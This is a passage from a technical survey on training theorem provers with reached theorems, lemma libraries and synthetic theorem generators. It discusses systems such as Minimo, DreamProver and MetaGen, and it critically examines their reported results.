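Minimo instead measures how surprising a completed proof is to the current policy. The measure is the proof log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives to the steps of the proof. For a proof whose k steps have probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, it is

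ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ

This equals the logarithm of the probability that the policy would produce the whole proof step by step. Lower values indicate harder proofs.

For example, the policy might initially give the three steps in the proof of 2 + 1 = 3 the probabilities in the middle column of the table. After some training, it might give them the probabilities in the right-hand column.

| Step | Probability before training | Probability after training |
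|---|---|---|
| Apply the second axiom | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Apply the first axiom | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Replace 2 + 0 with 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Whole proof (product) | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Log-likelihood | −3.91 | −1.02 |

Before training, the policy would produce this proof in about one in 50 attempts, and afterwards in more than one in three. The proof is the same, but it has become easier for this prover. For comparison, Poesia and Goodman multiplied probabilities in the same way for a program that chose its steps at random, and their estimate of one in a trillion for x + 1 = 2 corresponds to a log-likelihood of about −27.6.

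The measure has two weaknesses as a guide to mathematical difficulty. It falls with every extra step, so a long routine proof can seem harder than a short one that depends on a clever idea. Ten steps with a probability of 0.6 each give −5.1, lower than the −3.91 for the proof above, even though that proof includes a step with a probability of only 0.1. The measure also depends on which proof the search found. If the search took a detour and later steps used the results, deleting irrelevant steps doesn't remove the detour, and an easy theorem gets a low value.

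Computing it requires only the policy and the proof, so the program can do this as easily for reached theorems as for conjectures the prover set out to prove.

### How reached theorems train the conjecturer

Minimo ranks its proofs by log-likelihood and labels each proven statement according to its proof's rank. Statements with the least likely 10% of proofs are "hard", those with the most likely 50% are "trivial", and the remaining 40% are "easy".

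The conjecturer then trains on the statements together with their labels, so it learns how hard statements differ from trivial ones. In the next round, the program gives it the label "hard" and has it write new statements to match. The label plays the same role as the goal that the policy receives as an input. It lets the conjecturer learn from statements of every difficulty, while the program can still ask it for hard ones.

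Relabeling is especially useful at the start of training, when the conjecturer writes nearly random statements and the prover proves few of them. Without reached theorems, the hard label might go to only one or two statements in a round, too few to learn anything general from. Reached theorems add many more statements, each with a proof. They also help correct the conjecturer. For example, after it wrote the false equation 2 + 1 = 0, relabeling gave it a true equation about 2 + 1 to train on.

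The labels also change as the prover improves. A proof with a log-likelihood of −3.91 in an early round might be among the hardest tenth then but fall in the trivial half later, when the policy assigns higher likelihoods to most of its proofs. The conjecturer therefore has to keep producing harder statements to get the same label. This is meant to give Minimo the gradual rise in difficulty that Aygün and colleagues' prover needed from its problem collection.

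But because the thresholds are percentages, some statements are always labeled hard, even if nothing in the round is difficult. Having many near-duplicates makes this worse. Suppose a round produces 100 varied theorems, and relabeling adds 900 statements like 5 = 5. All 100 varied theorems may then fall in the least likely tenth, and the conjecturer will treat even the easiest of them as hard. The filter for repeated statements reduces this risk, but only for exact repeats.

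Poesia and colleagues tested whether the conjectures became harder over time, with and without relabeling. Those results need separate discussion because they depend on a policy that changes during training. A simpler question is whether practice on invented statements helps the system prove theorems that people care about.

### Tests on human-written theorems

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo in three domains: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. They did three runs in each domain, each with a different random seed. A run had five rounds of 200 conjectures, and each proof search could use up to 1,000 expansions. Each run therefore used at most a million expansions to attempt 1,000 conjectures, far fewer than the millions of proofs that Dong and Ma's Lean model attempted.

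The axioms are the only mathematical knowledge that changes between domains. In the public code, switching domains requires a different configuration file but no change to the conjecture-and-prove loop.

The third domain, groups, covers only commutative groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The order in which the operation combines two elements can matter. For instance, rotating a triangle and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first. Minimo's axioms for groups include commutativity, the rule that order never matters, so some of its theorems are false for groups in general. The extra axiom also makes many equations easy to prove, since swapping two elements is always allowed.

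The researchers tested Minimo on human-written theorems from two sources it had not trained on. The logic theorems come from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. The ten arithmetic problems come from the Natural Number Game, an online game that teaches people to use Lean by having them prove basic facts about addition and multiplication. Minimo got better at both as it trained on its own conjectures, without seeing any human proofs or learning which theorems the test would contain.

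The prover's improvement on textbook theorems is good evidence that the practice transfers. The conjecturer could have found statements that were hard for its own prover but unrelated to ordinary mathematics, in which case the prover's scores on those theorems would have stayed flat. The improvement also suggests that relabeled facts like 2 + 1 = 3 are at least not harming the policy.

The tests are too small to give a good estimate of how large the benefit is. With ten arithmetic problems, one additional proof raises the success rate by ten percentage points. The number of logic problems is also unclear, because the paper's main text refers to 35 theorems from Kleene but the appendix lists 30. A run that proved 15 of them would have a success rate of 43% if there were 35 and 50% if there were 30. This discrepancy does not affect the direction of the trend as long as the total stayed the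 same throughout, but it makes small differences hard to interpret.

The theorems are also not difficult for existing software. A truth table can settle any statement of classical propositional logic by checking every combination of true and false, and Kleene's examples have only a few letters each. Minimo's contribution is to show that a program can learn to prove such statements from the axioms alone, without a collection of problems or example proofs.

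Minimo's conjecturer also isn't guided by the test theorems. It looks for any statement that is hard but provable, so any benefit for Kleene's theorems is a side effect. p-doom's *Goal-Conditionally Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* later modified the code to make training depend on a goal. Its developers claim that the modified version solves human-supplied problems faster than the original, but they give no figures.

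A more basic limit is that Minimo has no lemma library. It trains on the theorems it proves, which changes the probabilities of future steps, but it cannot cite those theorems in a later proof. If a proof needs 2 + 1 = 3, the prover has to derive it again from the axioms, which takes three steps each time. Every step lowers the chance of finding the whole proof, so Minimo still cannot prove theorems that build on many earlier results, even when its policy can prove each part.

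## How do reached theorems become reusable lemmas?

Ota and colleagues' prover keeps a library of lemmas, all of them reached theorems, and can cite them in later proofs, which Minimo cannot do. This can make proofs far shorter, because later lemmas can build on earlier ones.

### Why proofs without lemmas grow so long

Suppose the axioms are that house 0 on an endless street is red and that the house after any red house is also red. Without lemmas, a proof that house 1,024 is red has to go house by house, which takes 1,024 steps.

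Lemmas allow longer jumps. Applying the second axiom twice proves that if any house is red, so is the house two further on. Applying that lemma twice gives a jump of four houses, and the tenth lemma gives a jump of 1,024. Each lemma takes two steps to prove, so proving that house 1,024 is red takes 21 steps, including the final jump from house 0. For house 2³⁰, the proof takes 61 steps with lemmas and about a billion without.

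Logicians use the name "cut" for the rule that lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed that any proof in standard logic can be rewritten without cut. But the cut-free proof can be exponentially longer, as it is here.

Long proofs are also harder to learn from. Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, compare two learned provers. A flat prover trains on proofs with every lemma written out in full, while a hierarchical prover solves each shared part once and reuses it. They show that the flat prover's chance of success is at least

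1 − L(η + c·eᵖ)

Here L is the average number of steps in the proofs the prover trains on, and the expression in parentheses is the risk of failure per step. That risk depends on how often the right step is missing from a short list of likely ones (η) and on how badly the prover imitates its training proofs (e). The terms c and p are constants. If the risk is 0.001 and proofs average 21 steps, the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 97.9%. If they average 1,024 steps, the result is negative, so the formula no longer guarantees any success.

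The hierarchical prover can therefore need exponentially less training data to get the same guarantee. The flat prover may do better than its guarantee, so this doesn't prove it will fail. Sonoda and colleagues also note that a prover has to find and prove lemmas before it can use them; for reached theorems, the search has already done that work.

### Proof search on a stack

Ota and colleagues' prover works on a stack of formulas that starts out empty. Three of its four actions, Ax1, Ax2 and Ax3, each put one of the three axioms on top of the stack. The third axiom is (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A), where ¬ means "not". The fourth action, MP, applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. The top one must have the form X → Y and the one below it must match X. MP then replaces both with Y.

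The program works out which formulas to substitute for the letters, and it keeps the result as general as possible. The policy therefore never has to choose among the infinitely many versions of an axiom. This is how the prover reaches A → A in five actions:

| Step | Action | Stack afterwards, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ax1 | A → (B → A) |
| 2 | Ax1 | A → (B → A); A → (B → A) |
| 3 | Ax2 | A → (B → A); A → (B → A); (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) |
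| 4 | MP | A → (B → A); (A → B) → (A → A) |
| 5 | MP | A → A |

In step 4, the program replaces C with A so that the second axiom's opening part, A → (B → C), matches the formula below it. This leaves (A → B) → (A → A). In step 5, it replaces B with B → A so that A → B matches the last copy of the first axiom. This leaves A → A.

MP uses up both of its formulas, so a proof that needs the same intermediate result twice must derive it twice, as in Sonoda and colleagues' flat prover.

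### What a failed run adds to training

Suppose the original goal was (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)), which this run failed to reach. Ota and colleagues count a formula as a reached theorem whenever it is alone on the stack, because the actions up to that point are a complete proof of it. This happens after step 1, where the theorem is the first axiom, and again after step 5.

The formula on top after step 4 is also a theorem, but it doesn't count because another formula lies beneath it. The actions Ax1, Ax2 and MP alone would have proved it. Minimo's method of tracing a proof back and deleting unneeded steps could recover it, but Ota and colleagues use only complete runs from the empty stack.

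Each reached theorem then becomes the goal for all the actions that led to it. Every training example consists of a stack, the action taken there and the new goal:

| Stack before the action | Action to imitate | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Ax1 | A → (B → A) |
| Empty | Ax1 | A → A |
| A → (B → A) | Ax1 | A → A |
| Two copies of A → (B → A) | Ax2 | A → A |
| Two copies of A → (B → A), then the second axiom | MP | A → A |
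| A → (B → A), then (A → B) → (A → A) | MP | A → A |

None of these examples contains the original goal. A run can last at most seven actions, so this one has two left. If the policy chooses Ax1 and then MP, the stack will hold only B → (A → A), and this theorem will add seven more examples.

The program also adds every reached theorem to a goal buffer, a growing collection of goals for later runs. Random runs provide the first entries. After that, each run picks its goal uniformly at random from the buffer. The prover therefore only aims at theorems it has reached before, so the system needs no conjecturer and spends no time on false statements.

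Training consists of 25 rounds of 8,192 runs each. The program discards the training examples after every round but keeps the goal buffer, so a theorem that the prover reached once by luck remains a goal. The policy can then learn to prove it reliably.

### Choosing which theorems to store

Every stored lemma adds an action that puts the lemma on the stack as if it were an axiom, so the library must contain only selected lemmas.

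Researchers faced this problem before anyone applied hindsight relabeling to proofs. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) studied HOL Light and Flyspeck, two large libraries of human-written formal proofs. These proofs contain millions of intermediate statements, but people had named and reused only a tiny fraction. Kaliszyk and Urban scored the statements by estimated usefulness and gave automated provers the best ones, up to millions, which helped the provers prove significantly more new conjectures. They could use so many because a learned filter picked out the relevant ones for each conjecture. Ota and colleagues have no such filter, so their policy has to consider the whole library at every step.

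Lemmas are chosen from the reached theorems in two stages. The first stage drops any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, (A → B) → (A → B) is A → A with A → B substituted for A, so it is dropped if A → A has also been reached. This doesn't weaken the prover, because modus ponens makes the substitution when a proof needs the special case.

They then rank the remaining theorems by how reliably the policy can prove them again. If a theorem has been the goal of n runs and m of them proved it, its reprovability score is

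(m + 1)/(n + 2)

The theorems with the lowest scores enter the library. The added 1 and 2 keep the score close to one half until there is enough evidence, as these examples show:

| Runs with this goal (n) | Successful runs (m) | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None yet | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 98 | 0 | 0% | 0.01 |
| 98 | 24 | 24% | 0.25 |
| 98 | 97 | 99% | 0.98 |

Two theorems in the table have been used as goals, but no run aimed at them has succeeded. The one with 98 failed runs ranks far ahead of the one with two, whose failures may just be bad luck. The axioms also enter the goal buffer as reached theorems, but the policy soon learns to prove them every time, so they have high scores.

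Like Minimo's proof log-likelihood, the score measures difficulty for the current policy. Detours affect it less, because it counts successes by any route instead of being based on a single proof. But it needs many runs per theorem. With 20,000 theorems in the buffer, the 204,800 runs of a full training period would give each about ten attempts, and a theorem whose ten attempts all failed would still score 0.08.

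The score also doesn't measure usefulness directly. Ota and colleagues choose hard theorems because a stored theorem replaces a difficult part of a later proof with a single action.

### How the library extends the search

Ota and colleagues repeated the whole process for six generations. They trained a new policy in each generation because new lemmas change the set of actions. The first five generations added 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 lemmas, and the sixth added none, for a total of 38.

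Lemmas greatly increase the number of possible proofs of up to seven actions. Each axiom step adds a formula to the stack and each MP removes one, so a seven-action proof contains at most four axiom steps and three uses of MP. With three available axioms, there are at most 3 proofs with one axiom step, 9 with two, 54 with three and 405 with four. The first generation could therefore reach at most 471 theorems, however many runs it made. Adding 20 lemmas raises the number of possible proofs to about 1.4 million, although many of them fail because the formulas don't match.

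The prover eventually discovered tens of thousands of theorems, so nearly all of them depended on lemmas. Their full proofs can be much longer than seven actions. A second-generation proof can use four lemmas that each took seven actions, which brings its full length to 31 actions. By the sixth generation, the limit is 8,191 actions. Ota and colleagues store each lemma with its proof from the axioms, so a program can expand any later proof and check it.

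Poesia and colleagues had collected 30 problems from Kleene's textbook, which were used to check whether these theorems included any that people care about. The prover had found proofs for nine of the problems (30%). GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, proved seven (about 23%).

The prover reached these nine theorems without having the test problems as goals, a good result for a system that started from three axioms. The result is weak evidence about how the prover compares with GPT-5, because the prover made more than 1.2 million runs, GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, and their scores differ by only two problems. GPT-5 was also given each theorem to prove and had been trained on human mathematics. Ota and colleagues say they do not claim to outperform leading language models in general.

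This work used a single propositional system, where a truth table can decide whether any formula is a theorem. Arithmetic and set theory have no such test, and their proofs often need steps, such as induction, that this system lacks. Ota and colleagues leave richer systems to future work. They also don't compare their selection rule with a simpler one, such as storing general theorems at random, so it is unclear how much the reprovability score contributes.

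### Can another prover use the lemmas?

To check whether the lemmas help models other than the policy that discovered them, Ota and colleagues gave language models the library in the prompt and tested them on the same textbook problems. The success rates of GPT-4o and all the GPT-5 versions improved.

One problem that GPT-5 at high effort solved only with the lemmas was A → (¬A → B), which means that a statement and its negation together imply anything. Its proof used two of them:

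- Lemma 1: ¬A → (A → B)
- Lemma 2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

Lemma 1 is the same as the goal except that its two assumptions are in the opposite order. Lemma 2 looks less useful because it is the second axiom with an extra assumption D, and it does not appear among the textbook problems.

Counting actions shows what each lemma contributes. A direct proof from the axioms takes 15 actions. Seven of these prove Lemma 1, so storing it cuts the proof to nine. The proof then applies the second axiom to Lemma 1 and adds an extra assumption to the result, which takes four actions. Lemma 2 does both in two, so the whole proof takes seven:

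Ax1, Lemma 1, Lemma 2, MP, Ax2, MP, MP

A person would probably not have chosen to store Lemma 2, but here it brings the proof within the prover's own seven-action limit.

GPT-5 at high effort solved at least two other problems only when it had the lemmas. Each problem was attempted only once, so chance may account for part of the improvement. But success rates rose for several models that weren't used to choose the lemmas, which is better evidence that the lemmas are useful than the size of the library.

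### Measuring usefulness by reuse

A more direct way to judge a lemma is to measure its effect on later proofs. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (Kasriel, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of test to Minimo. Its system, UseFor, rewards a theorem based on how well later proofs can reuse it and how much it increases the likelihood of those proofs, rather than on its own difficulty.

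The two criteria can give different results, because later proofs may often use a lemma that saves them almost nothing, such as one that replaces a single easy step. The second criterion can identify such lemmas. In the earlier example, the untrained policy produced the three-step proof of 2 + 1 = 3 with probability 0.02. If the policy instead chose a stored lemma for this fact with probability 0.2, any proof that needed the fact once would become ten times as likely.

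Kasriel and colleagues trained UseFor from scratch in arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory. They evaluated its theorems by counting how often proofs used them and by asking a language model to judge their usefulness. They report that UseFor produced many theorems that were useful by both measures. But a language model may favor statements that look like familiar textbook lemmas, and it could easily have rejected Lemma 2. Ota and colleagues' test avoids this problem because the models had to prove something with the lemmas.

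Counting reuse can also show that a library isn't working. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn’t*, examined LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas for the proof assistant Isabelle, and TroVE, which stores small Python programs for solving math problems. The original papers reported higher accuracy for both systems, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that the systems very rarely reused anything they had stored. The gains must therefore have come mostly from something else, so a higher score alone does not show that a lemma library is useful.

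### Lemmas rewritten by a language model

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) aims to build a library for Lean that provers would actually reuse. Xujie Si worked on both this system and the critique of LEGO-Prover. DreamProver uses existing language models without further training and alternates between two stages for five cycles.

In the wake stage, a language model tries to prove about 100 training theorems in one area of mathematics, using the current library. If it fails to prove one, it writes a proof outline with gaps, and the system turns each gap into a separate theorem to prove. The system also checks that these smaller theorems together prove the original. The smaller theorems differ from most reached theorems because the model chose them as parts of a plan.

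In its sleep stage, DreamProver groups similar theorems, and a language model proposes more general lemmas for each group. DreamProver drops near-duplicates and keeps only the lemmas it can prove in Lean. When the library is full, DreamProver removes the lemmas that later proofs have used least, which keeps the total below 100. The method of Ota and colleagues can choose only among theorems that its search has reached, whereas DreamProver can store a general lemma after encountering only special cases of it.

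Zhang and colleagues then counted how often DreamProver used its lemmas on new test problems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as the language model:

| Area | Lemmas in the library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Theorems proved | Proved with a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

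DreamProver used a lemma in about 71% of its successful proofs, in clear contrast to LEGO-Prover. But reuse varied by area. The inequality lemmas it used appeared 2.7 times each on average. In number theory, at least 21 of the 29 lemmas were used only once, and at least half of the library went unused.

In a further experiment on the 154 inequality problems, the selection of lemmas made a large difference. DreamProver proved 104 problems with its full method and 55 without a library. It proved 76 when it built the library in a single pass instead of over several cycles. When it also skipped grouping similar theorems, the library became too large and DreamProver proved only 53, about as many as without a library.

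DreamProver also did better than Hilbert, an earlier system that splits problems into parts and is unrelated to Ota and colleagues' axioms. With the same language model, Hilbert proved 89 of the inequality problems. DreamProver's proofs were about half as long on average, and it produced 48% less text per problem, counting the model's hidden reasoning.

It is less clear that DreamProver discovers its lemmas. Zhang and colleagues note that they are typically well-known theorems, which a language model may remember from its training data. To test DreamProver on less familiar mathematics, they used problems in plane geometry and machine learning theory, with definitions and theorems that Lean's main library lacks. On 122 hard problems in machine learning theory, GPT-5.3-Codex proved 59 on its own and 95 as part of DreamProver. On 19 olympiad geometry problems, it proved none on its own and seven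 as part of DreamProver. However, the model on its own had to write each proof in one piece, while DreamProver could also split problems into parts, so the lemmas may account for only some of the gain.

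## How do reached theorems compare with theorems made by a generator?

A theorem generator doesn't need a search for a proof of some other statement, as relabeling does. It starts from known facts, applies valid steps to them and keeps the results, all of which are theorems. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (Wang and Deng, 2020) points out that this is much easier than proving, because a generator can produce any theorem, while a prover has to find a proof of one particular statement.

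Most of the generators in this section date from 2020 to 2022.

### How MetaGen builds a theorem

Wang and Deng's generator, MetaGen, works in Metamath, a formal language whose only rule of inference is substitution. A Metamath theorem consists of an assertion and any hypotheses needed to imply it. For example, one theorem has the hypothesis A = B and the assertion (A F C) = (B F C), where F stands for an operation. Replacing A with 2, B with 1 + 1, C with 2 and F with + gives a proof step from 2 = 1 + 1 to 2 + 2 = (1 + 1) + 2.

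A full proof is a tree of such steps, with the assertion at the root and the hypotheses at the ends of the branches. Each statement inside the tree is the root of a smaller tree, which is a proof in its own right. MetaGen collects all these smaller trees from human proofs and then adds new ones by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a theorem from the human library, favoring those that human proofs use often.
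2. For each of its hypotheses, choose a tree from the collection whose root matches the hypothesis. The match determines what replaces the variables in that hypothesis.
3. Write an expression for each variable that appears only in the assertion.
4. Attach the chosen trees to the new proof step and add the result to the collection.

For example, suppose the new step proves that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1. If the collection has a tree that derives x > 0 from x³ > 0, MetaGen can attach that tree to the step. The new theorem is that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1. Later theorems can build on the combined tree, so their proofs can grow longer.

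Step 2 also prevents some useless theorems. If MetaGen could substitute freely, it could turn the hypothesis A = B into 1 = 2, and any assertion follows from a false hypothesis. Step 2 rules this out by requiring a match with an existing proof, as long as the existing proofs contain no false statements. But MetaGen can still combine contradictory hypotheses when it attaches trees. If a tree derives x > 0 from x = 5, MetaGen can produce the theorem that x² = 1 and x = 5 imply x = 1. Wang and Deng accept such cases because checking hypotheses for consistency can be as hard as proving theorems in general.

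### What MetaGen learns

Two neural networks make the choices in steps 2 and 3. The relevance network scores up to 2,000 matching trees, and the substitution network writes the missing expressions symbol by symbol.

When human proofs are available, the networks learn to imitate them. Each step of a human proof shows which smaller trees the person combined and which expressions they substituted, so MetaGen learns to derive the kinds of facts that people derive.

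When human theorems are available without their proofs, MetaGen has no proof steps to imitate, so Wang and Deng train it by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for theorems that resemble human ones. They tried two measures of resemblance. The first is the probability that a small language model trained on the human theorems assigns to the new theorem. The second comes from a classifier trained to distinguish human theorems from synthetic ones, and the reward is higher when it classifies MetaGen's theorem as human. Both measures give every theorem a score, so the reward isn't sparse.

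A third version has no networks and makes both choices at random.

### What the synthetic theorems added

Wang and Deng used MetaGen's theorems to train Holophrasm, an existing Metamath prover that searches backward from its goal. They tested it on 2,720 theorems from set.mm, Metamath's largest library. The last three columns give the number of test theorems proved.

| Human proofs in training | Synthetic theorems available | Without synthetic theorems | With random MetaGen | With trained MetaGen |
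|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 219 | 346 | 357 |
| 2,179 | 1 million | 454 | 457 | 472 |
| 21,786 | 10 million | 557 | 565 | 600 |

The top row exaggerates the benefit because Holophrasm without any training proofs is a weak baseline. A version that also needed no training proofs, but chose theorems by the symbols they share with the goal, proved 312 theorems.

Training the generator mattered most when the prover also had human proofs. With no human proofs, random theorems accounted for 127 of the 138 additional successes. With all the human proofs, random theorems added 8 successes, while theorems from the trained generator added 43. This suggests almost any correct proof helps an untrained prover, but a prover that already has good examples needs new examples that are more realistic.

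The 43 additional successes came from using about 460 synthetic theorems for every human proof. They also depended on filtering out training steps whose goal a single known theorem proves. When Wang and Deng kept those steps, the total fell from 600 to 574. Human proofs helped far more per example. Doubling them from 2,179 to 4,358 raised the total to 476, about as much as adding a million synthetic theorems did.

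### Random derivation from axioms

MetaGen's synthetic theorems build on thousands of human ones, whereas Aygün, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems*, used only axioms. Their generator, the forward proposer, resolves two axiom clauses, then repeatedly resolves the latest result with another clause, choosing at random among the available steps. After ten steps, the last clause becomes the theorem.

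In the earlier family example, a run could first derive C7, which means that any child of Bob is a grandchild of Alice. Resolving C7 with "Bob is Charlie's parent" gives "Alice is Charlie's grandparent". A two-step run would end there, with that statement as its theorem.

The researchers generated 25,000 training theorems for each of ten sets of axioms from TPTP. A basic prover then searched for a proof of each theorem, and a clause-scoring network trained on the successful searches rather than on the generator's own derivations.

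They then tested the network on 606 human-written TPTP theorems. The basic prover proved 255 of these, and the better of two network designs raised the total to 326. The researchers also trained this design on the basic prover's proofs of the TPTP theorems. That version proved 45 theorems that the basic prover had missed, compared with 77 for the version trained on synthetic theorems. However, the synthetic training set was much larger, since the TPTP set contained at most 255 proofs spread over ten domains.

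Random derivation tends to produce huge clauses. Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues (2021), in *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data*, therefore made smaller results more likely with a softmax rule. In its usual form, this rule gives a clause with s symbols a probability proportional to

e^(−s/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 10, a clause with 10 symbols is about seven times as likely as one with 30. For each domain, the researchers tried different temperatures and numbers of steps and kept the combination whose theorems were hardest for E. They considered only combinations with an average clause size of at most 64 and at least 500,000 distinct theorems in a sample of a million.

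They also trained the prover continuously, so it attempted new theorems with its latest network and learned from the proofs it found. After two days, their best prover proved 72% of the 606 TPTP theorems, compared with 54% for the best 2020 version. The generator, the networks and the training method all changed between the two versions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the better generator.

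### A teacher that learns to set problems

In *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, Laurent and Platzer (2022) trained a generator, which they call a teacher, to write problems about program loops for a separate solver.

For example, suppose x starts at 1 and y at 0. While y is less than 1,000, the loop adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. To prove that x ≥ y at the end, the solver needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop, stays true after each pass and implies the conclusion. x ≥ y isn't enough by itself, because it holds after the next pass only if x + y ≥ y + 1, which means x ≥ 1. Keeping x ≥ 1 true requires y ≥ 0. The three statements together form an invariant.

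Generating such problems at random and discarding the invalid ones leaves mostly trivial problems, because trivial problems are the most likely to be valid. A teacher rewarded only for valid problems can likewise learn to avoid types of problem that are often invalid. Laurent and Platzer's program therefore starts by drawing a random list of features, such as a loop that contains an if-statement. The teacher gets a higher reward for a valid problem that has more of these features. The program then shuffles the problem and adds irrelevant parts for further variety.

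Laurent and Platzer first trained the teacher, which then supplied 50,000 problems to the solver. They tested the solver on Code2Inv, a set of 132 programs, without letting it search or backtrack. Random choices solved 18.4% of the programs, a solver trained on problems from an untrained teacher solved 39.7%, and one trained on problems from the trained teacher solved 61.5%.

The last two solvers differed only in whether their teacher had trained, so the result is good evidence that the choice of training problems matters. But an ordinary tree search without any learning solves all 132 problems in a few seconds each, so the result does not show that the teacher made harder problems solvable. The variety comes from a list of features that experts wrote by hand, and a new domain would need a new list.

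### How the two sources differ

A generator's theorems depend on its design. The forward proposer uses axioms and a random rule, MetaGen uses a human library, and the teacher uses its list of features. Reached theorems depend on the target problems and on how the prover currently searches, so they change as the prover improves, while a fixed generator can run out of useful theorems. Firoiu and colleagues' best prover solved nearly all the synthetic problems in most domains, which left it little more to learn from them.

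Reached theorems are also likely to be closer to the targets. The search starts with the negated conjecture, so many of the clauses it derives share the conjecture's symbols and assumptions. A forward proposer has no information about the conjecture. The search can still derive clauses from the axioms alone, or clauses with hundreds of symbols, and these may be far from the targets. MetaGen gets closer to its targets by imitating human theorems, which is possible only where people have already written many.

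Once a search has run, collecting its reached theorems takes almost no extra computation. The search itself takes a lot, but a system built to prove the targets has to attempt them anyway. MetaGen's theorems need no search because each comes with its proof. A forward proposer derives a theorem in a few steps, but the prover may then spend up to five minutes trying to prove it. Firoiu and colleagues ran their larger network with 1,024 processes and 32 specialized chips for two days, while Aygün and colleagues ran relabeling on about as many processors for seven days. The hardware and tasks were too different for these totals to show which source needs less computation.

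The sources also differ when the prover is too weak to prove anything. MetaGen still works, because its proofs don't come from the prover. Relabeling works as long as the search derives some new clauses, which is how learning started in the medicine domain. The forward proposers are weaker here because their prover must find its own proofs, but in practice random derivation produces enough easy theorems for the basic prover to start learning.

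Training on the generator's own derivations would remove this weakness. It would also make the method very similar to relabeling, because a forward proposer is in effect a proof search without a goal. The main remaining difference would be whether the target problems influence what the search derives.

### Do synthetic theorems transfer poorly?

In the relabeling preprint, Aygün and colleagues argue that synthetic theorems can be very different from the targets, which makes transfer difficult. In their slides for the 2022 version, they make the milder claim that synthetic data "does not help enough". They give no measurement in either source.

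In their own earlier work from 2021, training on synthetic theorems transferred substantially to TPTP, raising the share of theorems proved from 42% to 72%, although neither the generator nor the prover had seen a TPTP problem before the test.

However, the gap between nearly 100% on most synthetic domains and 72% on human theorems shows that transfer was incomplete. One reason may be the form of the theorems. A forward proposer produces only single clauses that follow from the axioms, so it cannot produce theorems that add hypotheses of their own or claim that something exists. Firoiu and colleagues found that 471 of the 606 TPTP theorems (78%) have a form it can produce. The table sets this share beside the 2020 results in five domains:

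| Domain | TPTP theorems | Share the generator could produce | Proved by the basic prover | Proved after synthetic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory (FLD1) | 78 | 96% | 9 | 20 |
| Field theory (FLD2) | 105 | 97% | 6 | 23 |
| Knowledge representation (KRS1) | 41 | 98% | 4 | 11 |
| Geometry (GEO8) | 128 | 54% | 78 | 100 |
| Number theory (NUM9) | 30 | 13% | 4 | 4 |

Number theory fits this explanation, since the generator could produce few of its theorems and training didn't help. But almost all the field-theory theorems have a suitable form, and the trained prover still missed about three-quarters of them. The prover may have had too few hard theorems to train on, because the 2020 generator produced many more easy ones.

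None of these experiments compares generated and reached theorems directly. The relabeling preprint has runs with and without relabeling, but no run that trains on synthetic theorems instead. A rough comparison is possible because Firoiu and colleagues' ten sets of axioms also appear in the preprint. Adding up the preprint's results for those axioms gives the last two rows:

| Training | Problems | Basic prover | Trained prover |
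|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic theorems | 606 | 42% | 72% |
| Target problems without relabeling | 615 | 32% | 53% |
| Target problems with relabeling | 615 | 32% | 77% |

The prover trained with relabeling scored five points higher, and its problems included more field theory, which is difficult for these provers. But it had seven days to practice on the same problems that determined its score, while the prover trained on synthetic theorems had five minutes for each problem and had never seen any of them. The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence about which source of theorems is better.

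The claim that synthetic theorems transfer poorly is too strong, though these theorems clearly left room for improvement. A fair test would change only the source of the training theorems and keep the prover, targets and computing budget the same. It could also include a run that uses both sources, since generated theorems might help most before the prover can derive much of interest.

### What later systems kept

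Lean provers built on pretrained language models depend less on a generator for their first proofs, but they still need many problems to practice on. Some of the largest collections now come from human mathematics. *HunyuanProver* (2024) obtained 20 million Lean statements by training a model to translate problems from ordinary language. Unlike MetaGen's theorems, these statements come without proofs, so the prover must find the proofs itself. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) takes its reinforcement-learning problems from public datasets and formalized textbooks, and drops any that its model has proved more than three times.

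Other researchers still generate theorems directly. Wang and Deng expected this to be difficult in proof assistants where tactics work backward from a goal, because a generator would need tactics that run in reverse. LeanNavigator, the system in *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025), instead uses ordinary tactics to explore a graph of proof states. Any path of tactics from a state to the finished state proves the starting state's goals. The system produced 4.7 million theorems, and a model trained on them outperformed earlier provers on two Lean benchmarks. *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) also generates intermediate proof states and steps for Lean without existing solutions.

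Firoiu and colleagues suggested training the generator together with the prover, so that what counts as a difficult theorem would change as the prover improved. Dong and Ma's STP does something similar. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes it as using a language model to propose conjectures just beyond the prover's current ability. Unlike the forward proposer's theorems, these conjectures may be false.

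## Which parts of a failed Lean proof can become training theorems?

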